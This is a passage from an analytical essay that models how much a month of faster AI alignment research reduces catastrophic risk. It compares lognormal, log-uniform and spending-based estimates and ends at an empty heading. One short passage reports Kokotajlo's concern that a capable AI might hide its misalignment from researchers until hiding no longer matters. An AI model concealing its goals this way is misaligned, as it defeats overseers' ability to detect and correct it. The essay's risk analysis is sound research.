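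For the other date, researchers have mostly offered descriptions. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) sets out three scenarios. In the optimistic one, techniques that already existed in 2023 are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, avoiding catastrophe takes a substantial scientific and engineering effort, which could succeed. In the pessimistic one, nobody can reliably control an AI more capable than people, and the right response is not to build it. The company gave no probabilities and planned for all three.

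Two of its researchers have since taken positions within the intermediate scenario. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Evan Hubinger considered current models fairly well aligned but argued that researchers had not yet met the hardest parts, such as supervising systems smarter than their supervisors. Jan Leike published *Alignment is not solved but it increasingly looks solvable* in January 2026. He has for years favoured building AI researchers just capable and trustworthy enough to take over the remaining alignment work, which would leave people much less to do themselves if it succeeds.

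The two titles are compatible, because a problem can be hard, unsolved and solvable. To calculate the value of a month, a forecaster needs to know how long the solution will take, and neither title indicates whether that is two years or twenty.

Kokotajlo comes closer to giving one. In his late July interview with Luisa Rodriguez, which she wrote up with Cox, he said that alignment is probably solvable with enough time but that he does not expect anyone to solve it in time. He dismissed the idea that three months could be enough and thought the work would probably take more than a year. If only humans did the research, he thought even a decade probably wouldn't suffice. If people had a decade to build trustworthy AI researchers of human ability, and ran a billion copies at a hundred times human speed, he found it plausible that the copies could finish in a few years. So his median for human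 research alone is more than 120 months, and his median for research with AI help depends on when such AI researchers exist and whether anyone can trust them.

These remarks also help explain why hardly anyone publishes a full distribution. A forecaster of AI capabilities can extend a measured trend, such as coding speed or revenue, until it reaches a chosen level. Alignment has no agreed measure of progress and no agreed level at which the work is complete. In 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, sketched curves of alignment's difficulty on a scale from trivial through the steam engine and the Apollo programme to impossible, but positions on that scale can't be converted into months.

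Researchers might even believe that they have finished when they have not because, as Kokotajlo points out, a capable AI might realise that it is misaligned and hide this until hiding no longer matters. A forecaster could then learn little from past successes about how much work remains. The forecaster also has to decide how much of the work AI will do, because AI's share makes the completion date depend partly on the same advances as the deadline. The date also depends on whether governments and companies leave time for the research.

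### The lognormal formula

If both dates follow lognormal distributions and are independent, the overlap integral has an exact solution. Let μ_A and μ_C be the natural logarithms of the median completion date and the median deadline, in months from today, and let s_A and s_C be the two widths. Then

f_D(0) = exp(−Δ² / 2s²) / (s√(2π)) × exp(−m + v/2)

where

Δ = μ_A − μ_C

s² = s_A² + s_C²

v = s_A² s_C² / s²

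m = (μ_A s_C² + μ_C s_A²) / s²

The formula comes from replacing time t with its logarithm, x = ln t. Each lognormal density is a bell curve in x, divided by t. The integral therefore contains the product of two bell curves, divided by t², and since dt = t dx, one factor of t cancels. The product of the bell curves is a third bell curve, with mean m and variance v, multiplied by a constant that shrinks as the two medians move apart. That constant is the first part of the formula. The second part is the average of the remaining 1/t, or exp(−x), over the third bell curve.

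In one example, both medians are 70 months, with s_A = 1.0 and s_C = 0.8. Δ is zero because the medians are equal. The total width s is √1.64, or 1.28, and the first part is 0.312. With v = 0.39 and m = ln 70, the second part is 1.215/70, or 0.0174. Their product is 0.0054 per month, so with q = 1 a month of faster research reduces the risk by 0.54 percentage points. We calculated this and all other results from the formula below.

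The next table keeps the same widths. A width of 1.0 around a median of 70 months puts two thirds of the probability between 26 and 190 months, and a width of 0.8 around 14 months puts two thirds between 6 and 31. The row for 30 months corresponds to mid-2029, halfway between the two April medians for the automated coder. It also suits someone who accepts the November forecast but thinks control would be lost more than a year after AI surpasses the experts. Each figure is in percentage points per month, with q = 1.

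| Median deadline | Median completion 24 months | 70 months | 120 months | 240 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months (AI Futures Project, November) | 2.01 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 30 months (middle of its April medians) | 1.36 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| 70 months (Metaculus) | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 282 months (Forecasting Research Institute) | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

(Our arithmetic.)

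### What the medians change

The highest figure in the table is about 36 times the lowest, and both are for a forecaster who expects alignment to be solved within two years. If AI becomes dangerous in 14 months, the research may or may not finish in time, and a month of faster research reduces the risk by 2 points. If AI becomes dangerous in 2050, the research will almost certainly have finished long before, so a month reduces the risk very little.

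In the column for 70 months, the timeline affects the value of a month much less than it affects the chance of being late. Moving the median deadline from the Metaculus date to the end of 2027 raises the chance of being late from 50 percent to 90 percent, but raises the value of a month from 0.54 points to 0.66. The value is slightly higher with a median deadline of 30 months, where the chance of being late is 75 percent. Setting the derivative of the formula to zero shows that the value peaks when the median deadline equals the median completion time multiplied by exp(−s_A²), which is 26 months for a completion median of 70 months and a width of 1.0.

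A forecaster who shares that view of the research but isn't sure where the deadline falls within the next six years can therefore use a figure of about 0.6 or 0.7. The figure is somewhat lower if the deadline is very near. A median of eight months, around the middle of the range that worries Lifland, gives 0.48. If the dates are independent, the figure can't exceed 0.94, the peak of the completion curve, whatever the forecast of the deadline.

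The institute's date reduces the value to 0.13 points, because the research then has only a 14 percent chance of being late and the cases in which a month matters are spread over decades. This figure assumes that the milestone arrives before 2100. If the chance of that is 80 percent, as the experts estimate, and there is no danger otherwise, the value is 0.10 points. Someone who trusts the forecasts for 14, 70 and 282 months equally should average the three results, as the previous section explained, which gives 0.44 points.

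The formula also shows which worlds account for the value. Within the integral, the logarithm of the shared date follows a bell curve with mean m − v, so half of the value comes from dates before exp(m − v). For a completion median of 70 months and a deadline median of 14, this is 18 months from now. Half of the value of faster research therefore comes from worlds in which dangerous AI arrives by the middle of May 2028 and researchers finish the work within a month after that. Many people think alignment is very unlikely to be solved so soon. The completion forecast in the example puts the chance at about 9 percent, and someone who thinks 1 percent is closer would need a later median or a narrower distribution.

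Kokotajlo's views fit the columns on the right. If the deadline is in 14 months and the median completion time is 120 months, a month is worth 0.29 points. If the median is 240 months, it is worth 0.08. He thinks AI is more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions, so his q must be at least about 50 percent, and the value becomes 0.15 to 0.29 in the first case and 0.04 to 0.08 in the second. A slowdown would make catastrophe much less likely, but including its 5 to 20 percent chance hardly changes the first case, because a month would still be worth 0.26 points with the median deadline moved to early 2040.

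We can roughly compare the formula with his other numbers. Even if the world adopts his group's plan, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent. If the current course has a risk of over 50 percent, the plan removes at least 35 percentage points. In July his median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, so a delay to 2040 would last about eleven years, and each month would reduce the risk by at least 0.26 points on average (our arithmetic). This agrees with the formula but gives it only limited support, because the plan also includes open research and a wider spread of AI capabilities, which he expects to help on their own. The first month of delay may also reduce the risk by a different amount than the average month.

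### What the widths change

The widths in that table are assumptions, and nobody has published a width for the completion date that could replace them. With the completion median fixed at 70 months, other widths give the following values.

| Width of completion (s_A) | Width of deadline (s_C) | Deadline 14 months | 30 months | 70 months | 282 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
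| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.07 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.16 |

(Our arithmetic, in percentage points per month, with q = 1.)

As with bell curves, halving both widths raises the value only when the medians are equal or nearly equal. The values vary less between forecasts when the deadline has Halstead's width of 1.5 instead of 0.8. The highest value in that row is about two and a half times the lowest, compared with almost six times in the row above, because the deadline forecasts now cover much of the same range of dates.

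With a deadline at 14 months, doubling the width of the completion forecast from 1.0 to 2.0 raises the value from 0.66 to 1.06. Widening a lognormal while keeping its median puts more probability on both very early and very late completion. The chance that researchers finish within 14 months rises from 5 percent to 21 percent, and at the larger width they have a 6 percent chance of finishing within three months.

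Few people who are unsure how hard alignment is would accept those odds. Their uncertainty is mostly about the upper end, whether the work will take ten years or fifty, and Kokotajlo is emphatic that three months is nowhere near enough. Expressing this uncertainty with a large s_A would overstate the value of a month if the deadline is near. It is better to use a moderate s_A and a later median, or to treat the very hard cases separately.

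The formula also assumes that the two dates are independent, but Kokotajlo's picture of a billion AI researchers suggests that they are not. AI that can do most alignment research might also be nearly able to take over, in which case both dates would come early or both late. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of the dates and the original widths, the value for a deadline at 70 months rises from 0.54 to 0.83. For a deadline at 14 months, it falls from 0.66 to 0.56, as it did for bell curves that were far apart.

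### If alignment is already easy, or out of reach

A lognormal distribution with a median of 70 months and a width of 1.0 gives almost no probability to Anthropic's two outer scenarios. The chance that alignment takes more than a century is only 0.2 percent, and the chance that the work is practically finished today is far smaller. Anyone who takes either scenario seriously has to add its probability separately.

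Let e be the probability that existing methods are already sufficient, and i the probability that nobody could finish the work in any relevant time. An extra month changes the outcome in neither case, so only the remaining cases contribute:

Per-month risk reduction = q × (1 − e − i) × f_D(0)

where f_D(0) comes from the lognormal for the intermediate cases alone. With the deadline at 14 months and the completion median at 70, a forecaster with e = 20 percent and i = 30 percent halves the value of a month, from 0.66 to 0.33 points.

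The two scenarios reduce the value of a month by the same proportion but move the risk of catastrophe in opposite directions. Suppose an optimist gives a 50 percent chance that alignment is already easy, a pessimist gives a 50 percent chance that it is impossible, and both use the same lognormal for the remaining 50 percent. With q = 1, the risk of catastrophe is 45 percent for the optimist and 95 percent for the pessimist, but a month of faster research reduces it by 0.33 percentage points for both.

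The value of i depends on the deadline. On the November forecast, with a width of 0.8, the chance that the deadline is more than ten years away is 0.4 percent. If alignment requires at least a decade of research, that research would almost certainly finish too late, even if the problem is solvable in principle. On the institute's forecast, the same chance is 86 percent, and ten or even twenty years of research could well finish in time. Two people who agree about the science may therefore give very different values for i because they disagree about when AI becomes dangerous.

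## Estimates that treat every doubling of difficulty as equally likely

A lognormal forecast of the required work needs a median, and hardly any alignment researcher offers one. Cotton-Barratt designed his 2014 model for people who can't estimate a median. His examples of hard problems include building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture and precisely describing human values. Nobody knows even to within a factor of ten how much work these will take, whereas an official can estimate fairly well the cost of giving every child a laptop. Dividing such a hard problem into parts helps little, because one part may contain nearly all the difficulty. Several people have since used this model, or something equivalent, to estimate the value of a career in AI safety.

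### From ignorance to logarithmic returns

Cotton-Barratt begins with a forecaster who knows nothing about the scale of the problem. Her beliefs should look the same whether she counts the work in hours or in centuries, and only a power law has that property. Once the field has done an amount of work z without solving the problem, she rules out every difficulty below z. Her beliefs then follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that the problem needs more than m times the work done so far is 1/m^α. The next unit of work therefore has an α/z chance of solving the problem.

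The value of α doesn't come from theory, and Cotton-Barratt suggests estimating it from a broad class of problems that people have solved. A forecaster who chooses a value of α is giving even odds of a solution by the time total work reaches 2^(1/α) times today's total, which is 4 times for an α of 0.5 and 1,024 times for an α of 0.1 (our arithmetic).

Real forecasters usually know a little more than this. They may be confident that nobody will solve the problem this afternoon, or suspect that nobody can solve it at all, and a Pareto distribution allows for neither. Cotton-Barratt therefore assumes only that a forecaster's beliefs form a smooth curve on a logarithmic scale and give no tenfold range of difficulty more than about a 30 percent chance. Such a curve can't have a very narrow peak, so he approximates it with a flat line between a lower bound x and an upper bound y, which is the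 log-uniform distribution. In the example he draws, the flat line is rarely wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range.

The chance that the field solves the problem before its total work reaches z is then

P(solved by z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

and one more unit of work adds 1/(z × ln(y/x)) to that chance. Economists would call these logarithmic returns. Each doubling of the total work adds the same amount to the chance of success, so a unit of work is worth half as much once the field has done twice as much.

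*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same model to the decision to join a field. If people are unsure of a problem's difficulty across three orders of magnitude, doubling all the work that anyone will do before the deadline changes the outcome in only one case out of ten. The post uses this result to criticise a common argument for joining, that the world will probably fall just short of solving alignment and an extra push would decide the outcome. That argument would be right if people knew the difficulty. The post recommends "moderate fatalism", in which people think they are unlikely to make the difference and consider the small chance worth the effort.

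Returns can also be logarithmic without any single threshold. Cotton-Barratt describes a field with many separate problems, with about the same number at each order of magnitude of difficulty, whose benefits are unrelated to how hard they are. If researchers solve the easiest first, each order of magnitude takes about ten times as much work as the one before and yields about the same benefit. Alignment could be like this, with each solved problem removing a little risk. A month of faster research would then help slightly in many worlds instead of decisively in a few, but the expected reduction in risk could be the same.

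### The value of a month

Suppose that the field's total work to date grows by a fraction g each month. Its logarithm then rises by g a month. The logarithm of the required work is equally likely to lie anywhere between ln z and ln y, so the chance of completing the work in any particular month is g divided by the length of that stretch. Since the completion curve is flat, the overlap integral reduces to

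Per-month risk reduction = q × P(deadline falls within the range) × g / ln(y/z)

where the range ends when the field's total work reaches y. If the total grows by 25 percent a year, g is ln(1.25)/12, or 0.0186. With an upper bound of 1,000 times the work so far, ln(y/z) is 6.91 and the range lasts 31 years. A month is worth 0.27 percentage points if the deadline certainly falls in that period and q = 1. We calculated this and the other results from the formula.

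Growth of 25 percent is a reasonable guess for the number of people. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), a university student's estimate of the value of a career, cites that figure from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. But g is the growth rate of all the work ever done, which equals the growth rate of yearly output only if output has been growing steadily for a long time. If output stopped growing today, the total would still increase, but by a smaller fraction each month, and after five years a month would be worth 0.13 points instead of 0.27.

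The next table applies the formula to three of the deadline forecasts from the previous section, each with a width of 0.8. Figures are in percentage points per month, with q = 1.

| Required work, as a multiple of the work so far | Growth of total work | Deadline 14 months | 70 months | 282 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 25% a year | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 25% a year | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
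| 10 to 1,000 | 25% a year | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 to 1,000 | 25% a year | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 100% a year | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.12 |

(Our arithmetic.)

In the first row, the deadline hardly affects the value of a month unless it is decades away. The work has a 96 percent chance of being late if the deadline is exactly 14 months away, and an 81 percent chance if it is 70 months away. But a flat curve has the same height in both months, so people who disagree about timelines can agree about the value of a month, which would happen only by coincidence with a lognormal curve.

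Raising the upper bound a thousandfold, as in the second row, only halves the value for the two nearer deadlines. Cotton-Barratt considers this a great advantage of the model. The upper bound is the hardest input to guess, but the formula takes its logarithm, so a bad guess rarely changes the answer by more than about a factor of ten.

The lower bound matters far more if the deadline is close. In the third row, the forecaster is sure that alignment needs at least ten times the work done so far. At 25 percent growth, the field takes over ten years to do that much, so with a median deadline of 14 months the value drops by a factor of about 200. For the latest deadline, the value rises slightly because the same probability now covers fewer years. Cotton-Barratt accounts for this with a separate adjustment for whether success is plausible at the current level of effort. He notes that this adjustment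 can reduce the value of work almost to nothing, as with sending people to other stars. He also describes a problem that combines a task of unknown difficulty with a long, predictable one. Alignment would be such a problem if any solution needed years of testing, and the first row would then be badly wrong for a deadline in 2027 or 2028.

The fourth row is for a forecaster who thinks the existing work might already be enough. Cotton-Barratt rules out difficulties below z only if researchers would have recognised success, and Kokotajlo warned that in alignment they might not. A forecaster who starts the range at a tenth of the work so far gives a 25 percent chance that alignment is already solved, which lowers the value of a month by a quarter.

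The faster growth in the last row makes a month more valuable if the deadline is near. It also shortens the range to ten years, so the work would almost certainly be complete before a 2050 deadline.

A range of 1 to 1,000 gives each tenfold range a 33 percent chance, slightly more than the 30 percent that Cotton-Barratt's definition of ignorance permits. To meet his limit, the bounds must be at least a factor of 2,150 apart, so at 25 percent growth a log-uniform forecaster who starts the range at today's total can't value a month at more than 0.24 points. A Pareto distribution doesn't cap the value of a month this way. With an α of 0.5, a month is worth 0.93 points if the deadline is imminent and 0.48 if it is 70 months away. With an α of 0.1, a month is worth 0.19 points if the deadline is imminent. But an α of 0.5 implies even odds of success within four times the work so far, a strong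 claim about alignment that hardly counts as ignorance of its scale.

### If others would solve it later

These figures are for moving the whole programme a month earlier. Cotton-Barratt's second essay covers the case where one person or funder adds work to a programme that others will continue. The extra work brings the solution slightly sooner and frees whoever would have done the last piece of work to do something else. He finds that the second benefit is small when the stakes are large and the solution may be far off, so we can leave it out here.

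To value the first benefit, he assumes that other people's effort grows at a constant rate whatever the newcomer does. The log-uniform distribution then gives every year in the range the same chance of bringing the solution. He multiplies that chance by the time saved and the yearly benefit, adds up the years and, for slow growth and a long range, gets

Value of one extra unit of work ≈ p × B / (R(0) × ln(y/z))

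where p is the chance that the field succeeds by the time its total work reaches y, B is the yearly benefit of having the solution and R(0) is the field's present yearly effort. The growth rate has disappeared from the formula. Faster growth makes a solution in any given year more likely, but it also reduces what one unit contributes, and over the whole range the two effects cancel.

A constant B suits a fusion reactor but not alignment, where the benefit depends on the deadline. With a known deadline T months away, the value of a month's extra work at today's rate is

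q × g / ln(y/z) × exp(−gT)

The last factor is the field's output today divided by its output at the deadline. For the first row's range and q = 1, an extra month's work is worth 0.21 points if the deadline is 14 months away and 0.07 if it is 70 months away (our arithmetic). It is worth more when the deadline is near because fewer people will have joined the field by then. So people who agree on the value of finishing a month earlier will disagree on the value of joining the field today if their timelines differ.

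### Forty-nine microdooms

The best-known estimate of this kind, *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* (2023), is based on the number of people in the field. It starts with 350 people and assumes that an ideal workforce of 100,000 would reduce existential risk by 20 percentage points, with the reduction growing with the logarithm of the workforce. One more career then reduces existential risk by 49 microdooms, or 0.0049 percentage points.

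The following formula reproduces that figure:

0.2 × ln(351/350) / ln(100,000) = 0.0000496

This is the log-uniform formula with a lower bound of one worker, an upper bound of 100,000 and a 20-percentage-point reduction in risk for covering the whole range. The range contains 16.6 doublings, so each doubling of the field removes 1.2 points of risk. On these assumptions, the 350 people already at work had removed 10.2 points, about half of what the field could ever achieve. If the post had spread the 20 points only over future growth, from 350 to 100,000 workers, the next career would have averted 101 microdooms (our arithmetic, here and in the conversions below).

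The 20 points represent the product of q and the chance that alignment is solvable in the relevant range. For example, a 40 percent risk if late and a 50 percent chance that a workforce of 100,000 would solve the problem would give 20 points. The post doesn't separate the two factors, and states only that its models assume an initial risk above 20 percent.

To get the value of a month, we replace one extra worker with a month of growth. At 25 percent a year, a field of 350 gains between six and seven people a month, and together they avert about 320 microdooms:

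0.2 × 0.0186 / ln(100,000) = 0.00032, or 0.03 percentage points

That is about an eighth of the 0.27 points in the earlier example. Most of the difference comes from replacing a q of 100 percent with the 20-point limit, and the rest comes from the wider bounds.

The size of the field affects the value of a career but not the value of a month. The student's career estimate cites a September 2025 count of about 600 people in technical AI safety and 500 in policy and other non-technical work. With 1,100 people instead of 350, one more career averts 16 microdooms, but a month of growth at 25 percent is still worth 0.03 points, because the field gains more people and each contributes less.

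Using the workforce in place of accumulated work also causes an error if the field grows. An extra person adds 0.29 percent to a workforce of 350, but adds a smaller percentage to the work done by the deadline if others join too. A commenter on the post objected that many more people would probably join, since the subject was attracting mainstream attention and the support of prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

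An interactive tool that Cotton-Barratt helped to build deals with this by having the user estimate how large the field will be when dangerous AI arrives. *How much does work in AI safety help the world* explains that the user also estimates the total existential risk from AI and the share of bad outcomes that doubling the field would avert. If the field grows from today's 1,100 people to about 4,000 over the next 70 months, one more member at that point would avert 4 microdooms under the microdoom post's assumptions. One reader of the tool's announcement thought that this undervalues people who join early, because some work can't be sped up by adding more people later. Cotton-Barratt agreed that something was missing but guessed that including it would change the answer by less than a factor of ten.

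### Average and marginal careers

The microdoom post also includes a "Pareto distribution model", in which the distribution describes workers' impact rather than difficulty. It assumes that 350 people have together reduced the risk by 10 percentage points, and that a tenth of them account for 90 percent of the effect. A worker at the 10th percentile then averts 14 microdooms, the median worker 31, and one at the 90th percentile 269. The mean is 286, higher than the figure for nine workers out of ten. A newcomer who doesn't know where she will fall in this distribution has an expected impact equal to the mean, but she will most likely achieve far less.

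That mean is almost six times the logarithmic model's 49 microdooms because the Pareto variant divides the total among everyone, while the 49 is the reduction from one more person. The two models nearly agree on the average. The logarithmic model implies that the first 350 people removed 10.2 points, an average of 291 microdooms each. Because returns diminish, the next person removes less than that average, by a factor of ln(350), or 5.9.

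In a third variant, the post drops diminishing returns and assumes that growth from 350 people to 10,000 would reduce the risk by 10 percentage points, with each added person contributing equally. Each career then averts 10 microdooms, and a month of growth from 350 people at 25 percent a year reduces the risk by 0.007 points. All three variants support the post's conclusion that one more professional averts at least one microdoom, but their agreement adds little evidence because each assumes a total reduction of 10 or 20 points.

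Commenters disputed whether an extra person helps at all. Some safety work may raise the risk or waste the time of people who could do better work, and where funding or supervision is scarce, a new recruit may only take someone else's place. Another commenter doubted that microdooms let people compare estimates without settling their other disagreements, since people who agree on how much risk some work removes in a given period may disagree about how long the danger will last. The post's defenders could reply that comparing careers requires putting a number on the effect. But one reader cited the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose staff distrust large values calculated from guessed inputs even in global health, where results are far easier to check.

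### Two estimates from 2026

The student's estimate directly assumes that each doubling of all the research ever done removes 5 percent of the remaining risk, the bottom of a range that a forum commenter had suggested. In a log-uniform model, 5 percent per doubling corresponds to 20 doublings between the lower and upper bounds on difficulty, or a factor of about a million.

The student set the risk of catastrophe at 0.75 percent and attributed that figure to the Samotsvety forecasters. In May 2026 one of the forecasters pointed out that their 2022 estimate was 25 percent. The student couldn't say where the lower figure had come from, warned that other numbers might be wrong too, and now endorses the post only as a demonstration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

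With the corrected risk, a doubling removes 1.25 points, and a month of growth at 25 percent a year is worth 0.034 points. With the original 0.75 percent it would be worth 0.001. The corrected figure almost equals the 0.032 points of the microdoom post, but the two posts differ enormously about a single career. The student considers a graduate who works for 3.6 years, until AGI arrives, at well below the average researcher's productivity. She contributes 1.7 researcher-years to a total of about 15,000, and the calculation counts only 30 percent of that, because somebody else might have done the job. The result is about 0.6 microdooms, roughly an eightieth of the 49 in the other post. (Working backwards from the student's total of $13.6 million, at $4,000 a life and 90 billion lives at stake, gives about 1.3 at the corrected risk, so the calculator must differ from this simple version.)

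*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (April 2026), on the forum LessWrong, assumes the field's total effect on the risk of extinction. In its middle case, 2,500 people working for five years have a 50 percent chance of reducing the risk by 5 percentage points. The expected reduction is 2.5 points, or 10 microdooms per researcher and 0.04 points per month of the field's work. In the pessimistic case, 10,000 people working for 20 years have a 1 percent chance of reducing the risk by 1 point. The expected reduction is then 0.01 microdooms per researcher and 0.00004 points per month, both a thousandth of the middle case's figures.

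These are averages, so like the Pareto variant they overstate what one more person would add. This problem affects the monthly figure less, because with logarithmic returns and steady growth every month of research adds the same amount. One reader asked whether most of the researchers were in fact working on product safety. The post's author invited anyone who thought that only 200 of them did useful work to adjust the estimate. That adjustment raises the figure for each useful researcher from 10 microdooms to 125, but a month of the whole field's work still reduces the risk by 0.04 points.

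| Estimate | Assumed reduction in risk | One career (microdooms) | One month (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, logarithmic | 20 points by 100,000 workers | 49 | 0.03 |
| The same post, linear | 10 points between 350 and 10,000 workers | 10 | 0.007 |
| *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, corrected risk | 5% of a 25% risk per doubling | 0.6 to 1.3 | 0.03 |
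| *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, middle case | 2.5 points in 5 years | 10 | 0.04 |
| The same post, pessimistic case | 0.01 points in 20 years | 0.01 | 0.00004 |

(The monthly figures and the careers in the last three rows are our arithmetic. The first three rows assume growth of 25 percent a year.)

Three of the five monthly figures lie between 0.03 and 0.04 points, but they depend on assumed reductions that nobody measured. The student admits making up the 5 percent per doubling, and the other two posts present their totals as inputs to try out. The value of a month is proportional to the assumed reduction, so if good research could remove 60 points of risk instead of 20, the microdoom post's monthly figure would triple.

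Faster alignment research could even increase the risk. A reader of the student's post argued that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to commercialise, which sped up its development. The student suggested assuming a 90 percent chance that each doubling of the field lowers the risk by 10 percent and a 10 percent chance that it raises the risk by 10 percent, for an expected reduction of 8 percent. The objection also applies to dates. If research that brings completion forward by a month also brings the deadline forward by two weeks, the gap shrinks by only about two weeks and the month is worth half as much. If it brings the deadline forward by more than a month, the research increases the risk.

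## Estimates built on research spending

Two published models measure alignment research in dollars instead of careers or years. Both were built to find how quickly donors should spend, so neither gives a value for a month of faster research. One contains enough numbers to calculate that value, and the other shows which numbers a forecaster would have to supply.

### A race measured in money

Dickens (2021), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, asked whether donors should spend faster if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near. In his model, all donors to AI safety share one fund. The date AGI arrives and the research spending needed to make it friendly are both unknown, and each follows a lognormal distribution. If donors have spent enough by the time AGI arrives, all goes well; otherwise, everyone dies.

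The model has six inputs: starting capital, investment return, and the median and standard deviation of both the required spending and the AGI date. Dickens assumes that money turns into research immediately and at any scale. He also lets donors change their spending rate only once a decade, because yearly changes would have given his software too many variables to solve for.

In Dickens's model, which he says is not correct, shorter AGI timelines call for faster spending. If the median AGI date is 2050, about 30 years away when he wrote, the best spending schedule peaks at about 3 percent of capital a year. If the median is ten years away, donors should spend 5 percent a year for the first decade and 1 to 2 percent after that if AGI still hasn't arrived. If it is 100 years away, they should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1 percent a year.

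This is the race between two uncertain dates again, with the required work priced in dollars and a risk if late of 100 percent. Dickens reports how fast to spend but not how likely humanity is to survive, and a spending rate alone doesn't determine the value of a month. A forecaster also has to know how much donors will have spent by a given date, Z, and how that compares with the median requirement, M. If the requirement has a width of s in natural-log units, the chance of completing the work in a given month is

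f_A = exp(−(ln(Z/M))² / 2s²) / (s√(2π)) × (that month's spending / Z)

Averaging this over the possible dates of AGI gives the value of a month, as in the overlap integral.

Suppose donors spend 3 percent of their capital a year and investment returns replace it. After ten years they have spent 30 percent of the capital, and another month adds a 120th to that. Suppose also that AGI arrives at that point and s is 1. If the median requirement is also 30 percent of the capital, a month is worth 0.33 percentage points. If the median requirement is ten times as large, a month is worth 0.02 points at the same spending rate (our arithmetic).

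Dickens values survival by the logarithm of the money left afterwards, so the best schedule in his model carries slightly more risk of extinction than it could, in return for more money later. The commenter William Kiely objected that the leftover money is trivial next to the survival of humanity. Dickens replied that an earlier version had only minimised the risk of extinction and had also favoured faster spending when AGI was near. He changed it because donors who can spend on nothing else will obviously spend a lot on safety. In the earlier version, if returns were low and AGI was near, donors would spend a little each decade and then everything they had left, usually in or just before the decade of greatest danger.

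Another commenter asked what happens if the field is short of people instead of money. Dickens tried the model with 1 percent of the required labour available today, a 20 percent return on recruiting and training, and AGI expected in 2050. The best plan was for everyone to recruit and train until 2050, and only then to put about 30 percent of each decade's labour into research. On those inputs, a month spent training others today would reduce the risk more than a month of research. Dickens was unsure he had modelled this correctly.

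Dickens (2026) returns to this question for his own donations in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*. He uses a median of seven years to a "singularity", after which money no longer matters, and concludes that he should give away about 20 percent of his starting wealth in the first year. This is far above the 5 percent from 2021, mostly because the method is different. He spreads donations evenly up to each possible date and averages the results. He leaves out investment returns and any requirement that research has to meet, so no one can derive the value of a month of research from the paper.

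### Research, influence and the S-shaped curve

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, do calculate a probability of success. They imagine a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk and can spend it on research or on influence over the people who build AI. Unspent money grows with interest. Each kind of spending adds to a stock, and with the inputs they chose, the two stocks change each year by

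Research: R′ = x_R^0.3 − 0.03R

Influence: I′ = c × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

where x_R and x_I are yearly spending on each. The exponents 0.3 and 0.2 produce steeply diminishing returns, since doubling the research budget produces only 1.23 times as much new research a year. Research loses 3 percent of its value a year as it becomes less relevant, while influence halves in less than three years unless the funder renews it. The factor c falls over time because more people compete to influence AI developers.

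The two stocks combine into a single number, preparedness:

S = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

γ is the weight on research, and ρ sets how easily the stocks of research and influence can replace each other. At ρ = 1, enough research makes up for having no influence. Cook set ρ to 0.3 because he thinks the problem is mainly technical but can't be solved in practice without influencing developers.

If AGI arrives when preparedness is S, the probability of success is

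Q = 1 / (1 + exp(−l(S − S₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve. It is nearly flat when preparedness is low, steepest where success is 50 percent likely, and nearly flat again when success is almost certain. S₀ is the preparedness that gives even odds, and l sets the steepness. The funder then maximises

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × exp(−dt) dt

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t. The discount rate d, set at 2 percent a year, covers other catastrophes that could make the work useless first. U is therefore roughly the probability that AGI arrives before any such catastrophe and goes well.

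The chance of success in this model rises gradually with preparedness, but the model is equivalent to one with a fixed but unknown requirement. Q is the probability that the required preparedness is below S, if forecasts of the requirement follow a logistic distribution, which resembles a bell curve. Reaching each level of preparedness one month earlier raises U by the integral of p(t) times the monthly rise in Q, discounted for other catastrophes. Apart from the discount, this is the overlap integral. The equivalence fails only if preparedness falls, because humanity could then be ready for AGI one year and unready the next.

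Cook and Corlouer chose three levels of difficulty and combined each with median AGI dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050. For each date, the last column gives the best average share of capital to spend per year up to 2030.

| Difficulty | Success if AGI had come in 2022 | Steepness (l) | Gain from one more unit of preparedness | Units needed for even odds | Best yearly spending (2030 / 2040 / 2050) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
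| Easy | 25% | 0.20 | 3.8 points | 5.5 | 25% / 18% / 15% |
| Medium | 10% | 0.10 | 0.9 points | 22 | 30% / 12% / 10% |
| Hard | 4% | 0.05 | 0.2 points | 64 | 35% / 8% / 5 to 6.5% |

(The gains and the units needed are our arithmetic. The gain is the slope of the curve at the 2022 starting point, l × Q × (1 − Q).)

An extra unit of preparedness is worth about 20 times as much in the easy setting as in the hard one, partly because the easy curve is steeper and partly because it starts closer to its midpoint. The timing of spending matters least when the problem is hard and AGI is far away. In the medium setting with a median AGI date of 2030, the best schedule raises U by 39 percent compared with spending 4 percent of capital a year forever. In the hard setting with a median of 2050, it raises U by less than 2 percent.

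### What a month's money buys

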